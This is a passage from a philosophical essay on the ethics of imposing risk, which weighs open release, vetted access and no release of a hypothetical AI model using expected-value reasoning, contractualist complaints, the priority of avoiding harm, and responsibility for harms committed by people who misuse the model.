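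Under the proviso about sound design, researchers need not adopt a safer procedure that would prevent the study from answering its question. Similarly, van de Poel's best-option rule considers only alternatives that can attain the same ends. In the release case, vetted access averts 320 deaths instead of 400, so it attains most of the same ends but not all. A developer could therefore correctly claim that the additional risk of open release is necessary to avert the other 80 deaths, but would still have to judge whether averting them is worth 90 other deaths.

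This regulation would not prevent much misuse, because it protects the people who take part in a study. J. J. Keller's *Criteria for IRB approval of research* also quotes its instruction that boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A board could therefore approve a harmless experiment whose results would help someone make a weapon. After the H5N1 studies, the US Department of Health and Human Services applied a similar requirement to some dual-use research. It decided in 2013 to fund work of that kind only if, among other conditions, there was no feasible alternative way to answer the same scientific question.

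### Douglas's reasons, and how far he retreats

Douglas gives three reasons for taking his procedure seriously. First, it fits common sense, which holds, for example, that a more probable benefit counts for more than a less probable one of the same size. Second, it agrees with some versions of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their consequences. Third, companies and governments have long used the method for major decisions, such as which kind of power station to build.

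The last reason is weak without evidence that those decisions turned out well. The appeal to common sense is also weaker than it seems, because Douglas includes in it the idea that good and bad effects deserve equal weight, and many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one.

Douglas considers six criticisms of the procedure and asks how much of it would survive if all of them were sound. Two concern what goes into the calculation. There may be no scale that measures everything of value, and there may be little evidence about the probabilities. Douglas answers that we should calculate with the best scale and estimates available, and treat the result as an imperfect indicator. The flu scientist could count quality-adjusted life years, which combine length of life with health. She would then have to consider separately what that measure omits, such as the privacy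 that everyone might lose to new security checks after an attack.

Two more criticisms concern how the calculations are done in practice. People may exaggerate dangers they remember vividly, judge in their own favour, or respond too little to the number of victims, and careful analysis takes time and money. Douglas replies that a criterion of rightness need not be a decision procedure. The right act might always be the one with the highest expected value, even if people came closer to choosing it by following simple rules. For example, scientists could work freely within the regulations and leave the calculations to an expert committee.

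Bias is a serious problem when the options are as close in expected value as they are in the release case. A developer who stood to gain from open release could make it rank above vetted access just by estimating the chance of an attack at 0.8% instead of 1%. Open release would then be worth 320 and vetted access 312, and few outsiders could show that the lower estimate was wrong.

The last two criticisms would mean that the right act sometimes has a lower expected value than another. One is that it may be right to avoid risk for its own sake. Suppose that publishing a result has a 50% chance of a good use worth 100 and an independent 50% chance of a bad use worth –100. The expected value is zero, the same as for not publishing, but publishing brings a one-in-four chance of ending up at –100, which a cautious person would rather avoid. The other is that an agent's relation to the harm may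 matter, for example when the agent only foresees harm that somebody else commits.

Douglas suggests that expected value could still be the default. Equally probable and equally valuable outcomes would get the same weight unless someone had a sound argument for treating them differently. He acknowledges that this is very different from the procedure he began with. It also favours those who are indifferent to risk, because only those who favour caution have to argue for their position, and caution could equally well be the default.

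Small changes in the weights can change which option is better in the release case. If deaths from the attack counted double, open release would be worth 200 and vetted access 300. If attack deaths counted less than eight-ninths as much as the deaths the model averts, perhaps because the attacker does the killing, open release would be better.

### Hansson's two counterexamples

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson describes two choices in which maximising expected value seems to rule out a reasonable moral view. In one, the options are a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies and a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so if every death counts equally, maximising expected value requires choosing the second. Yet many people especially want to avoid large disasters and would prefer the first.

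If the two expectations were equal, as in a pair of risks that Hansson (2005) discusses in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, someone who maximises expected value could pick either option, and could use an aversion to disasters to break the tie. In the case of the fifty deaths, however, the expectations are unequal, and avoiding the disaster means accepting twice as many expected deaths.

The other counterexample is about fairness. The choice is between exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of being killed and exposing a hundred people to a probability of 0.01 each. The first option has fewer expected deaths (0.9 rather than 100 × 0.01 = 1), so maximizing expected value means choosing it. Hansson thinks it is reasonable to refuse, because it would be unfair to place so much of the risk on one person.

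If the hundred risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is 0.99^100, or about 37%, compared with 10% if one person bears the whole risk. Someone who simply wanted to avoid any death would therefore also spread the risk, even if they didn't care about fairness.

Hansson has an earlier example without this complication. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and only one repairman can stop it. If the managers send him in, he has a 0.9 probability of dying in an explosion. If they release the gas outside instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.001 probability of dying from it, so ten deaths are expected and it is almost certain that someone will die. Hansson says that a rational decision-maker may still refuse to send the repairman, to avoid treating him unfairly and infringing his rights. Fairness here adds about nine expected deaths, many more than in the case of the hundred people,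 so someone who agreed with Hansson about that case could reasonably disagree with him about this one.

### Replies for expected value

The traditional defence of maximising expected value is that it gives the best results in the long run. Hansson imagines a region that can expect 300 traffic deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 with optional ones. With so many accidents, chance largely evens out, so making belts compulsory will save about 100 lives a year. He accepts the argument for road safety but not for a single decision about a rare event, because there is no long run in that case.

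A defender of maximising expected value can reply that each rare decision belongs to a larger set, across which the policy will do well. Hansson agrees that this works for decisions like how to regulate car equipment. But people can handle only a limited number of decisions together, and some catastrophes, such as nuclear war, are too big for any number of good decisions to offset.

The long-run argument gives little support to vetted access. In at least 99 years out of 100, open release would save more lives, because no attack would happen under it. Vetted access has the higher expected value only because it does so much better in the remaining year. Even over 10,000 independent decisions just like this one, open release would have about a one-in-six chance of saving more lives in total. Anyone who prefers vetted access for its expected value must therefore think expected value is the right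 guide even when a decision won't be repeated often enough for the results to approach the average.

Another reply is to count more of an outcome's effects when valuing it. Hansson's first counterexample assumes, as he notes, that fifty deaths are exactly fifty times as bad as one. But a disaster that kills fifty people may also overwhelm hospitals or destroy a village. If that made it as bad as 150 separate deaths, its expected harm would be 0.0015, and the risk of a single death would have the better expected value. This is a good answer for disasters with such effects. It doesn't help someone who thinks that many deaths at once call for special caution even without those effects. It also does little for the repairman, whose complaint is about the odds he was given and would remain if he survived.

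A defender might instead argue that Hansson's verdicts are correct. Suppose the possible victims in the first counterexample are randomly chosen residents of a town of 1,000 people. Each resident then has a one-in-a-million chance of dying under the option that could kill one person and a one-in-two-million chance under the option that could kill fifty, so everyone in town is safer under the second option. *Risk Ethics* notes that people worry more about plane crashes than about car accidents, even though car accidents are more likely, and that some see refusing to give disasters extra weight as a protection against excessive caution.

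This reply is persuasive when the victims are random, as in the release case, but less so for the second counterexample. If a lottery picked one of the hundred people to face the 0.9 probability, each would begin with a 0.009 chance of death instead of 0.01, so all of them would have reason to agree. But there was no lottery, because only the repairman could do the job. Whether benefits to others can justify his risk depends on how risks and benefits are distributed, which a sum over everyone leaves out.

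Decision theorists have also proposed keeping the general method but replacing the probabilities with other numbers, called decision weights. If each probability is transformed separately, the weights no longer add up to one. In 1982 the economist John Quiggin avoided this by ranking the outcomes from worst to best and letting each weight depend on the outcome's place in the ranking. A cautious person can then give the worst outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. Utilitarians could adopt such a rule too, because, as Hansson points out, utilitarianism does not strictly entail maximising expected utility. However, the weights apply to outcomes regardless of who suffers them, so they address the worry about disasters but not the one about fairness.

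### Options, time and units

Much of the result depends on choices the analyst makes before calculating anything, including which options to compare. If the developer compares only open release and no release, open release passes both rules. It no longer does once vetted access is added, and a fourth option could change the result again. Suppose the developer could openly release a weaker model that would avert 380 deaths and carry a 0.2% chance of the attack. Its expected net benefit would be 380 – 20 = 360 lives saved, more than any of the original three options.

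Douglas warns against assuming that a scientist must either publish in full or not at all, since she might publish only part of the work or restrict its distribution. He adds that more options do not always make the decision easier, because those that allow more good uses may also allow more misuse. The result also depends on which decisions are considered together. Hansson (2010), in *Cost–Benefit Analysis*, gives the example of a plan that makes the best use of the roads but is a poor transport policy because it ignores the railways. Combining every related decision does not solve this, because it runs into the same difficulties as central planning.

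The time horizon can matter just as much. The release case covers one year, but a developer who lets anyone copy a model cannot take the copies back. Suppose better models replace this one after a year, so it brings no further benefit, but the copies give the attacker another 1% chance. Over two years, open release would be worth about 200. Vetted access would still be worth 310 if the developer closed it after the first year. A longer horizon could also favour open release, if researchers used the copies to develop treatments that saved lives later.

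The ranking also depends on the unit of measurement. Counting only deaths makes the release case simple, but it gives convenience no value. Suppose the model saves each person it serves an hour a year, worth $20, and vetted access provides 80% of this benefit. An analyst who values preventing a death at $10 million would add the equivalent of 200 lives saved to open release and 160 to vetted access. Open release would then rank higher, with a total of 500 against 470, even though it would still cause ten more deaths on balance than vetted access. The ranking would stay reversed at any value below $40 million per death.

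Hansson thinks that people often misunderstand the monetary values assigned to lives. Such a value means that society tends to pay, or ought to pay, up to that amount to save a life, not that anyone may pay it for the right to kill. Without monetary values, people would still have to compare unlike harms, such as juvenile diabetes and death. He regards such comparisons as part of every major social decision and says that cost–benefit analysis makes them explicit.

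The figures in these analyses can come from odd sources. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed a new limit on arsenic in drinking water, it based the value of a life on studies of the extra pay that male workers receive for dangerous jobs. A critic pointed out that the agency could have looked at what people pay for bottled water. Estimates based on willingness to pay also give more influence to the rich unless the analyst corrects for income. Analyses also tend to leave out effects that are hard to quantify, such as social isolation. Some analysts respond that one can put a price on these too. Hansson is more comfortable with the other common response, treating the analysis as only one input to a decision.

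### Ratios and differences

Analysts sometimes report the ratio of benefits to risks instead of the difference. The ratio is 400 to 100, or 4, for open release and 320 to 10, or 32, for vetted access. Both measures favour vetted access, but the ratio exaggerates its advantage, since it is eight times as high for a policy that saves only ten more lives on balance.

In other cases, choosing by ratio leads to the wrong option. Suppose the developer gave the model to a single hospital group, which would avert 10 deaths and cause 0.01 expected deaths. The ratio would be 1,000, far higher than for vetted access. But the difference would be only 9.99, so choosing this policy over vetted access would result in about 300 more deaths. Comparing ratios favours small, very safe projects because a ratio doesn't measure the scale of the benefit.

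Ratios of benefit to risk also depend on how effects are classified. If open release helped defenders prevent an unrelated attack with 50 expected deaths, an analyst could count this as a benefit, making the ratio 450 to 100, or 4.5, or as a reduction in risk, making it 400 to 50, or 8. The difference between benefit and risk is 350 either way. Ratios are more useful when total risk has a fixed limit. A regulator who could allow only ten expected deaths a year across many small projects would do well to start with those that avert the most deaths for each one they cause.

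## Whose benefits can justify whose risks

Open release would save a net 300 lives, but 7.9 billion of the people it puts at risk would get none of the benefit.

### Adding everyone up, or taking people one at a time

In *Weighing Risks and Benefits*, Hansson (2004) distinguishes two methods. Under collectivist weighing, an option is acceptable if the total benefits across everyone outweigh the total risks. Under individualist weighing, which is much stricter, an option is acceptable only if the benefits to each exposed person outweigh the risk to that person.

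The conventional risk analysis that engineers and regulators apply to industry is collectivist, while the ethical appraisal of clinical trials, like other practices that began in clinical medicine, is individualist. Hansson thinks this difference grew out of traditional habits of thought and social relations rather than from an explicit comparison of the reasons for each method. That seems plausible. A doctor has undertaken to look after her patient, and would betray him by making him worse off for the sake of others. The designer of a chemical plant has no such relationship with the people downwind. But it isn't obvious that he owes them less, and Hansson finds it hard to reconstruct both practices from one consistent set of principles.

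The idea philosophers call the separateness of persons is a better argument for individualist weighing than medical tradition is. *One-by-One* (Steuwer, 2020) compares two families considering a move to the city so that a disabled child can have an arduous treatment. In the first family, the disabled child would lose friends and countryside but be cured, so the parents need only ask whether the long-term gain is worth the loss. In the second, a healthy sibling would bear the loss. Even if the gain and loss were the same size as in the first family, the parents would have to justify the move to a child who gets nothing from it.

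Open release passes the collectivist test, which is the same as the net-benefit rule, because its benefit of 400 exceeds its risk of 100. It also passes the individualist test for the people the model serves, whose average benefit is 320 times their risk. It fails that test for the other 7.9 billion people, who bear the same risk for no benefit. Vetted access also fails for them because it still exposes them to a tenth of the risk for no benefit, so withholding the model is the only option that passes the individualist test for everyone.

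If individualist weighing is applied this strictly, every exposed person can veto any risk, however small. The toast-maker's neighbour could veto making toast because she is exposed to the risk but gets no toast, so the paralysis problem returns.

The developer could pass the test by spreading the benefits. The 7.9 billion face about 99 expected deaths from the attack. If the benefit of averting 100 of the 400 deaths were spread evenly among them, each would gain slightly more than they risked, and the people the model now serves would still have the benefit of the other 300. Orthodox cost–benefit analysis, as Keating notes in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, uses a standard of potential improvement, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, but individualist weighing requires them to actually do so.

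Clinical research is less individualist than the label suggests, since American review boards may count the value of the knowledge a study is expected to produce as well as any benefits to participants. A healthy volunteer in an early drug trial may get no medical benefit. This is acceptable partly because volunteers know the risks and have agreed to them.

A study can put bystanders at risk without their consent. Suppose researchers test a vaccine made from a live, weakened virus, which a volunteer could pass on to his family. The review board must weigh the risks to subjects, but his family are not subjects. A conscientious board may well consider the risks to them anyway, but this requirement gives it no standard to apply. Neither of the usual justifications applies, since the family receive no treatment and nobody has asked them. They are in much the same position as the 7.9 billion,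 except that the researchers could ask them.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson's criterion falls between the two methods. He holds that the prima facie right not to be put at risk is overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. A person therefore compares living under the system with living without it, and does not need to benefit from each separate act. For example, a pedestrian whom a driver endangers may also drive and endanger other pedestrians, and both people may be better off than if nobody drove.

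The system has to be fair as well as beneficial. A town might get cheap medicine from a chemical plant but put all the danger on one street. The people on that street might still be better off than without the plant, but they could reasonably ask why they alone should bear the risk.

If people may exchange only permissions to impose the same kind of risk, those who build no AI gain little from the exchange. A developer and a farmer may each release a model that puts the other at risk, but the farmer has no model and no means of building one. His permission is about as useful to him as permission to fly an airliner over other people's land would be to Jeb, the Amish farmer.

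A developer might reply that the system should include other technologies. The farmer drives a tractor on public roads and takes antibiotics, so he imposes risks on others and has benefited from research that put others at risk. Including these makes the exchange look fairer, but if the system is wide enough, anyone who has ever taken an antibiotic must accept any risk that any laboratory creates. A more sensible test is whether the farmer would lose the benefits if the developer took more care. He would still have his antibiotics if AI developers vetted their users, so antibiotics cannot count as his return for the risk of an unvetted release.

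He could get something else, such as medical advice from the model or a share of the income. On the figures in the release case, the risk to each person is tiny, so a small benefit could be a fair exchange. But reaching 7.9 billion people would be difficult. If the developer doesn't reach them, Hansson's criterion supports neither open release nor vetted access.

### Complaints before the event and after it

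Contractualists also object to letting small gains for many people outweigh a grave loss to one. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is permissible if it is allowed by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, and the strongest individual objection prevails. In his example, a worker, Jones, is receiving agonising electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him requires interrupting a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes. Millions of viewers would be upset, but none has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's, so the broadcaster should interrupt the match.

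It is less clear what counts as a complaint when nobody knows who will suffer. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the dispute using an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless doctors give them one of three vaccines:

| Vaccine | Result |
|---|---|
| Disabling | Every child survives but loses the use of one leg |
| Risky | Each child has an independent 0.1% chance of dying and otherwise stays healthy |
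| Selective | 999,000 children stay healthy, and 1,000 whom the doctors can already identify die |

On the ex ante view, which Frick defends, a complaint depends on the prospects a person faces beforehand. A child's complaint against the risky vaccine is only 0.1% as strong as a complaint against certain death. The doctors should therefore prefer the risky vaccine to the disabling one, and the disabling one to the selective one. On the ex post view, a complaint depends on how someone ends up. The risky vaccine will kill about 1,000 children and is practically certain to kill at least one. Any child it kills has a complaint, because with the disabling vaccine that child would have lost only the use of a leg. The doctors should therefore choose the disabling vaccine.

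Frick supports the ex ante view by considering one child, Ann. If a healthy life is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the risky vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 and the disabling vaccine is worth 8. A doctor who cared only about Ann would give her the risky vaccine. The same reasoning applies to every other child, so the doctors could tell each child that they had done what was best for him or her.

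Rüger calls this argument "very seductive" but rejects it. In one of his cases, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes. He will either shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or shoot at the 25 made of heavy glass, disfiguring the people inside and reducing their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that she should be spared. But when the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which box, each hostage has an expected well-being of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's view, Zeta should then die. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should change the answer.

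Holm makes the more modest argument that the ex post view is still defensible. He suggests separating what makes an act wrong from what makes the decision to do it wrong. If a child will die, that fact makes giving the risky vaccine wrong, and the doctors' knowledge of that fact makes their decision to give it wrong. The argument about Ann would then be weaker, because a doctor treating her alone has good reason to expect her to live. Holm also worries that Frick's view would permit much riskier policies than people now accept.

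Endörfer has a different objection, about what happens to victims afterwards. Suppose the airlines can either pay $500,000 to anyone like Jeb who loses an arm to falling debris, or pay 50 cents in advance to each of the ten million people at risk. Both schemes have an expected cost of $5 million and an expected value of 50 cents per person, so a risk-neutral person has no ex ante reason to prefer either. But under the second scheme, it would be callous to tell Jeb after his injury that he has already received his 50 cents. The objection seems right, but it matters less in the release case, where the harm is death.

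### Doomed and luckless victims

In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) defends an ex ante view that would protect Zeta. He measures people's complaints by the objective chances they face, even if nobody knows those chances. Whoever is in the ordinary box is certain to die if the villain shoots at it, so that person has a full complaint against death.

Two cases he takes from Michael Otsuka show what difference this makes. A comet is bringing a deadly pathogen, and the government can contain it either by a method that causes a Florida man to lose his leg or by one that endangers 40 million Californians. In one version, the danger is a dust cloud that will kill the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is, but the person already exists and is doomed, so the Florida man should lose his leg. In the other version, a giant roulette wheel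 in the sky picks the victim by a truly random process. Until it spins, no one is doomed and every Californian has only a one-in-40-million chance of dying, so Steuwer thinks the government may let it spin.

Steuwer finds support in a wartime story, possibly apocryphal, about an air base where pilots had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Commanders could have raised this to one in two by loading half the planes with extra bombs and too little fuel to return. They refused, and Steuwer thinks this was because they objected to dooming anyone.

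In the release case, the developer could hardly know whether the victims would be doomed or luckless. If an attacker has already chosen a city and is waiting only for the model, the city's residents may face an objective risk far greater than one in 80 million, so their complaints are stronger. If the attacker's target depends on chance events that haven't happened yet, nobody has more than a tiny complaint. Steuwer says that people often have some information about which kind of risk they are dealing with. But the developer could have the same evidence and expect the same number of deaths in both versions, and it is hard to believe that open release is permissible in only one of them.

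### What the complaints favour in the release case

If we set aside hidden differences of this kind, the prospects are easy to compare:

| Change in a person's chance of dying, per million | Open release | Vetted access | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone the model serves | –3.99 | –3.20 | 0 |
| Someone it does not serve | +0.0125 | +0.00125 | 0 |

On the ex ante view, the developer should choose open release. Compared with open release, vetted access would raise the risk of death by about 0.79 in a million for each person the model serves, and lower it by only about 0.011 in a million for each person it does not serve. The complaint against vetted access is therefore some 70 times as strong as the complaint against open release, even though open release causes ten more expected deaths. This is because the benefit of open release is concentrated on 100 million people, while the risk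 is spread over 8 billion. A theory meant to protect individuals from being outnumbered here disregards most of humanity, because each person has so little at stake.

The ex post view can favour open release over vetted access. Steuwer argues that ex post contractualists should discount a victim's complaint by how unlikely it is that there will be a victim. Open release would avert 80 more deaths than vetted access, so if those deaths are independent, it is practically certain that somebody would die under vetted access whom open release would have saved. That person's complaint is hardly discounted. The attack has only a 1% chance of happening, so its worst-off victim has a complaint worth about 1% of a complaint against death, and the complaints of the other 9,999 victims cannot be added to it.

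Steuwer argues this point with the example of a gas that has a one-in-40-million chance of killing everyone in California. The expected number of deaths is one, the same as with the roulette wheel. But here every Californian's complaint is tiny on the ex post view too, so the ex post contractualist must either permit the gas or add complaints together. This is a serious weakness in the ex post view when it is used to judge a policy whose main danger is an unlikely catastrophe.

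When the harms on both sides are comparable, Endörfer would let the number of people harmed decide. He considers letting ambulances speed if speeding will kill one person but two would die if the ambulances obeyed the traffic rules. If the same reasoning applies to unlikely deaths, the developer can compare the 90 additional deaths that open release causes with the 80 that it averts, and choose vetted access. When only deaths are compared, however, this amounts to minimising the expected number of deaths.

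Fried argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that contractualists always end up aggregating or, worse, prohibiting almost everything. On the ex ante view, people know only their prospects, so they will choose roughly the principles that maximise total well-being. On the ex post view, people who know in advance that they will be the victim will reject any principle that permits the risk. Fried thinks that freedom to act and freedom from expected harm inevitably conflict, and that no principle can settle the conflict without considering how many people are affected.

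The release case supports only part of this. Fried's claim about the ex ante view assumes that benefits and risks are spread fairly evenly, and she treats other cases as exceptions. Here they are spread very unevenly, and the ex ante view gives a different answer from adding up, although that answer doesn't help the people at risk. The case better supports her broader claim, since reaching vetted access required a tie-breaker that counts deaths. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. That would give the 7.9 billion a further complaint, but a one-in-80-million risk would make it a very weak one.

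### Many small risks

The philosopher Tom Dougherty has argued that common sense about small risks is inconsistent. Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks*, identifies the two claims that supposedly conflict:

- It is wrong to give small benefits to many people instead of saving someone's life.
- It is permissible to expose a person to a negligible risk of death in order to give that same person a small benefit.

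Suppose a pill cures headaches but kills one patient in ten million. A doctor may surely give it to one patient, and the same reasoning applies to each patient after that. Once 100 million patients have taken it, we should expect about ten deaths, and the chance that nobody has died is about one in 22,000. The doctor seems to have traded lives for headache relief through a series of permissible steps.

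Kirkpatrick replies that the word "permissible" is ambiguous here, since it can apply to each act of treating a patient or to all of those acts together. Even if each act is permissible on its own, it doesn't follow that doing all of them is permissible, because the combination may carry a risk that no single act carries. If firing a gun at one person has a one-in-four chance of causing serious harm, firing it at two people has a chance of 1 − (3/4)², or about 44%.

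This blocks the inference but has an odd consequence, as one of Steuwer's cases shows. Everyone in California will lose a little finger unless the authorities treat the water with a chemical that gives each person an independent one-in-40-million chance of dying. Treating Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000 residents, has a 1% chance of killing anybody, while treating the whole state has a 63% chance. If the number of people matters in this way, it might be permissible to treat each county separately but not the whole state at once, even though each resident would face the same risk for the same benefit. Steuwer uses the case to argue against the ex post view, but anyone who judges the combined act more strictly than its parts has to explain this result.

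The developer can't divide open release into 8 billion small permissions, because making the model available to everyone is one act with a 1% chance of a massacre. The second claim also covers only risks that come with a benefit to the same person, so it doesn't justify endangering the 7.9 billion. The ambiguity does matter when there are several developers. If 100 developers each released a model with an independent 1% chance of enabling an attack, the chance of at least one attack would be 63%. Each release might be permissible if the other developers held back, even though all 100 together might not be. Kirkpatrick's distinction explains how both could be true, but not which developers should hold back.

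### Whether avoiding harm comes first

All these comparisons give a death the model averts the same weight as a death in the attack. Keating argues that avoiding harm has priority over conferring benefits, both in law and in ordinary morality. By harm he means an impaired condition, such as blindness, disease or a lost limb, and he counts death among the gravest harms. Harm takes away powers that people need whatever their aims are, while the value of a benefit depends on the life of the person who receives it. Extraordinary hand–eye coordination, for example, is indispensable to a top tennis player but of little use to a law professor.

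Some American legal standards seem to reflect this priority. A cost–benefit standard requires a company to take precautions until the next one would cost more than the harm it prevents. The feasibility standard requires it to reduce significant risks as far as it can without endangering the long-term survival of the activity. The strictest standard, which governs pesticide residue on food, requires a "safe" level regardless of cost. Keating finds a similar standard in a Wisconsin case about a hospital worker who became severely allergic to latex gloves. She won, even though doctors did not know about the allergy when she developed it, because people expect protective gloves not to injure them.

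The priority of avoiding harm gives the victims of the attack less protection than it might seem to. Suppose the model averts deaths by catching cancers early. A patient who dies because the developer withheld the model loses every power that someone killed in the attack loses. Keating holds that only something of comparable importance can justify risking serious harm, and saving a life surely qualifies. He does point out that the law forbids people to batter their neighbours but does not compel them to help. However, his argument about the importance of human powers doesn't establish this distinction between what agents do and what they fail to prevent.

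Keating's view makes more difference when the benefit is convenience. Open release ranked above vetted access once the hour each user saved was valued at $20. If Keating is right, no number of saved hours can make up for extra deaths, just as no number of disappointed viewers can outweigh the worker's agony in Scanlon's example. Vetted access would then rank above open release again.

But people impose risks of death for convenience whenever they drive to the shops, and Keating therefore accepts a background level of risk. Open release adds far less than that level to any one person's danger, but it also creates a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths. Whether the risk is significant depends on whether the regulator considers the danger to each person or the chance of many deaths.

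The feasibility standard gives a clearer answer. The developer would have to adopt vetting, because it reduces the risk tenfold and preserves four-fifths of the benefit, so it hardly threatens the survival of the activity. But the standard would also require vetting if vetted access averted only 200 deaths, as long as the service could continue. The developer would then prevent 90 expected deaths from the attack but fail to prevent 200 that open release would have averted. A rule designed for trading safety against profits works badly when a precaution also means saving fewer lives.

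### One release within a practice of openness

A developer might defend a release by arguing that it belongs to the wider practice of openly publishing software and research, which has helped many people, including some who have never used a computer. The philosopher Jonathan Quong defends ordinary driving in a similar way. He argues that a careful driver may drive to the cinema because careful driving in general is permissible. Its risks do not fall disproportionately on some groups, any harm is a side effect, and everyone benefits enough to make the risk acceptable. Even people without cars rely on buses and deliveries.

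Helen Frowe objects that Quong judges whether the risk is low enough by the particular journey, but whether the benefit is large enough by all driving. He considers the risk of the particular journey because nobody may drive on dangerous ice merely because most journeys are safe. Frowe would also count only the good that the particular act might do. Suppose an electrical fault gives a surgeon a 1% chance of burning someone when she turns on the light for a life-saving operation. The operation may justify that risk, but it doesn't justify another person's taking the same risk to light a hallway.

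Frowe's objection seems right. Suppose that nine AI models, released openly, would each avert 100 deaths with no risk, while a tenth would avert 20 deaths and carry a 1% chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. Releasing all ten would save an expected net 820 lives, so the practice is very beneficial, but releasing only the nine would save 900. The developer of the tenth model therefore cannot justify releasing it by citing the good that the others do.

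The practice would matter if its benefits depended on the tenth release. If withholding one model led other developers to stop publishing theirs, the calculation should include that loss. The developer would need evidence for this, because people can usually keep nine useful things while declining a tenth. A regulator may also find it too expensive to check every model. That could be a good reason to let developers release what they like, but as Frowe says of driving, the cost of preventing unjustified risks does not justify them.

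The surgeon's case is also relevant to the 7.9 billion people who get nothing from the model. Frowe assumes that the person who might be burned would have a duty to accept that risk to save the patient's life. If so, the 7.9 billion may have a duty to accept a one-in-80-million risk so that others can live, and the developer would not need to offer them anything in exchange. This is a more promising defence of release than any appeal to their own benefit, but it gives no reason to prefer open release to vetted access, which saves more lives on balance.

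Frowe adds that people who impose risks for their own benefit must be willing to bear the foreseeable losses, and may not fight off a potential victim who tries to shift those losses back onto them. A developer who profits from vetted access can meet part of this condition by cutting off a suspected attacker and accepting the lost income, but may be unable to cut off access after an open release.

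If nobody could tell the ten models apart in advance, each would avert 92 deaths on average and cause 10, so the expected results of each release would justify it. The argument from the practice and Frowe's argument about the single act would then support the same conclusion, but they support different conclusions once a developer has tested its model and knows that it is the tenth.

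## When the harm is done by someone who misuses the work

In the release case, people die in the attack only if an attacker chooses to kill them. The calculations so far have treated the 100 expected deaths under open release as if a malfunction in the model would cause them. The developer could object that this leaves out the attacker, who knows what he is doing and could stop.

### Whether the attacker's choice clears the developer

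In its strongest form, the objection is that a free and wrongful choice relieves everyone who acted earlier of responsibility for the result. Lawyers call such a choice a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act, and it can end an earlier wrongdoer's liability. The idea has some appeal. A murderer chooses to kill, and blaming his supplier can look like a way of excusing him. Without a limit of this kind, a chemistry teacher might be responsible for any poisoning a former pupil commits.

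Suppose a man runs into a shop, shouts that he is going to kill his brother and asks for a knife. The shopkeeper sells him one, and he kills his brother. The man acts as freely as any other murderer, yet the shopkeeper is plainly to blame too. Somebody else's free, wrongful choice is therefore not enough to clear the person who provided the means.

Blaming the shopkeeper doesn't excuse the killer, because responsibility is not a fixed amount that people divide among themselves. In Rappert and Selgelid's collection *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), the philosopher Seumas Miller gives the example of five men who kill a sixth by stabbing him once each. Each is fully responsible for the death, although no single stab was necessary or sufficient to cause it.

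Unlike the shopkeeper, who knew what his customer intended, the developer knows only that one of many users might be dangerous. Suzanne Uniacke, another contributor, describes a case in between. Anyone who becomes a bartender can foresee that, however careful they are, they will almost certainly serve someone who then drives drunk and may kill somebody. She thinks people are accountable for what others do if they can reasonably foresee it and provide the means or opportunity. Being accountable in this sense means having to consider the harm beforehand and justify one's part in it afterwards, and the bartender may well be able to do both.

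The case is different when someone foresees a harm but doesn't provide the means for it. Uniacke imagines the Gestapo threatening to torture or kill a hostage unless someone reveals where a Jewish family is hiding. A person who refuses can foresee what will happen to the hostage, but hasn't enabled the Gestapo to do it. The developer is more like the bartender, because both provide the means.

A low probability of harm makes an act easier to justify, but the act still needs a justification. Someone who gives a bomb to a stranger needs an excellent reason even if there is only a 1% chance that the stranger will use it. The same applies to open release, even if one could say that the developer does not foresee an attack because there is a 99% chance that none will follow. Miller does allow that people may bear no responsibility for a foreseeable harm that is improbable, lies in the distant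 future and involves many intervening agents. The attack in the release case is improbable, but it would happen within a year and require only one attacker.

### Doing harm, enabling it and making it more likely

An attacker who kills people does harm, and someone who gives him the weapon enables it. A person can also make an attack more likely without giving the attacker anything, for example by praising earlier attacks on television. In the release case, enabling an attack always makes it more likely, because the attacker has no other source of help.

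Byrne (2022), in *Increasing the risk that someone will die...*, argues that making a death more likely can wrong the victim even when somebody else does the killing. In his main example, a man called Gunslinger is determined to play Russian roulette with Ben, using four bullets and a revolver with eight chambers. Annie swaps the revolver for one with six chambers, and Gunslinger doesn't notice. This raises Ben's chance of dying from one in two to two in three, and Gunslinger kills him. Annie did not kill Ben, and there was never any risk that she would, so Byrne calls her act a mere risk imposition. But he thinks she obviously did a terrible thing to Ben.

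It is harder to say what made Annie's act terrible. Ben might have died anyway, and Byrne thinks there is no fact about what would have happened without the swap, because nothing settles exactly how hard Gunslinger would have spun the other revolver. It is unclear whether Annie caused the death, and causing a death is not always a wrong. If you send a friend to the shops and the friend accidentally kills someone on the way, you have not wronged the victim. A bystander who catches Gunslinger's eye just before he spins the cylinder also affects whether Ben dies, but does not wrong Ben. Byrne concludes that Annie wronged Ben simply by increasing the risk that he would die.

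This matters for misuse because investigators may never be able to establish that an attack would have failed without a particular model. If Byrne is right, the victims could have a complaint against the developer anyway. But the release could still have been permissible. Annie may have swapped the revolvers because a villain had kidnapped her children and would otherwise have killed them, and the deaths that the model averts might similarly justify the release.

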